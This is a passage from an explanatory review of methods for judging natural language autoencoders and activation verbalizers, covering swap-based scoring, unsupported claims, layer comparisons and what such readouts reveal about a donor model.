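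To check that the descriptions contain more than the topic, the team also swapped in the description of a closely related text. If the source is "Alice lent Bob a book", the swapped description comes from "Bob lent Alice a book", and the question is who lent it. The judge gives the correct answer one probability with the right description and another with the swapped one, and the score is the natural logarithm of the first divided by the second. For probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, it would be ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. A description that mentions only a loan would score zero. The same swap would work for UAV with ROUGE-L. Both predictions would answer the same question, so a lucky guess would raise both scores equally and cancel out.

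During training, the reconstructions improved and the descriptions became more useful, but the share of unsupported claims also rose. "Unsupported" only means that the source text doesn't back up the claim, so a correct statement about something the model represented internally but hadn't written would also count. One language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, made all the judgments.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, point out that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could satisfy its training objective by repeating the text word for word, so some of their tests are about the model instead of the text. In one test, Qwen3-8B had to report an author's age group, an essay writer's native language, or a book's period of writing. For almost all of the 32 prompt phrasings, it was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations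 than when it read the text.

Text recovery alone doesn't easily explain this, because an imperfect copy of the text shouldn't be more useful than the original. But the information was still in the text, since Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than Qwen3-8B when given the text. The descriptions revealed information that Qwen3-8B had picked up from the text but couldn't report when asked directly.

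Bazzani and Mossing measured the accuracy of the claims separately. Accuracy rose substantially when they added a short final phase of training that rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hedged.

### Recovering the passage as a result in itself

Zhao and colleagues could fairly reply that UAV is meant to recover the passage. They present the questions as a test of what information a verbalizer can recover from one layer of the donor. If the verbalizer answers correctly far more often than it could by guessing, the activation must carry information about the passage. This is true whether the decoder reads "France" directly or reconstructs "Normandy" first.

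This kind of readout is useful for comparing activations. Zhao and colleagues trained verbalizers with the same recipe on six layers of Qwen3-4B and got the best results from the middle and later layers. The questions and references were the same for every layer, so a general advantage in guessing can't explain the difference. Some of it could still come from variation between training runs, because each layer's verbalizer was trained separately. Li and colleagues also accept that such tests can show whether a model has lost information about its input during processing.

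A high score is weaker evidence about Llama, the donor model, than about the passage. A correct answer of "France" doesn't show that Llama had worked out the country, since the decoder may have inferred it. It also doesn't show that Llama would use the country in its next sentence. To test that, researchers would have to change the relevant part of the activation and see whether Llama's output changes.

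The verbalizer's purpose also matters. Bauer and colleagues argue that even if a model reading only the text matched an Activation Oracle on every task, the oracle would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains particular information. It would be no better than the text-only model for monitoring, because whoever is monitoring can already read the text.
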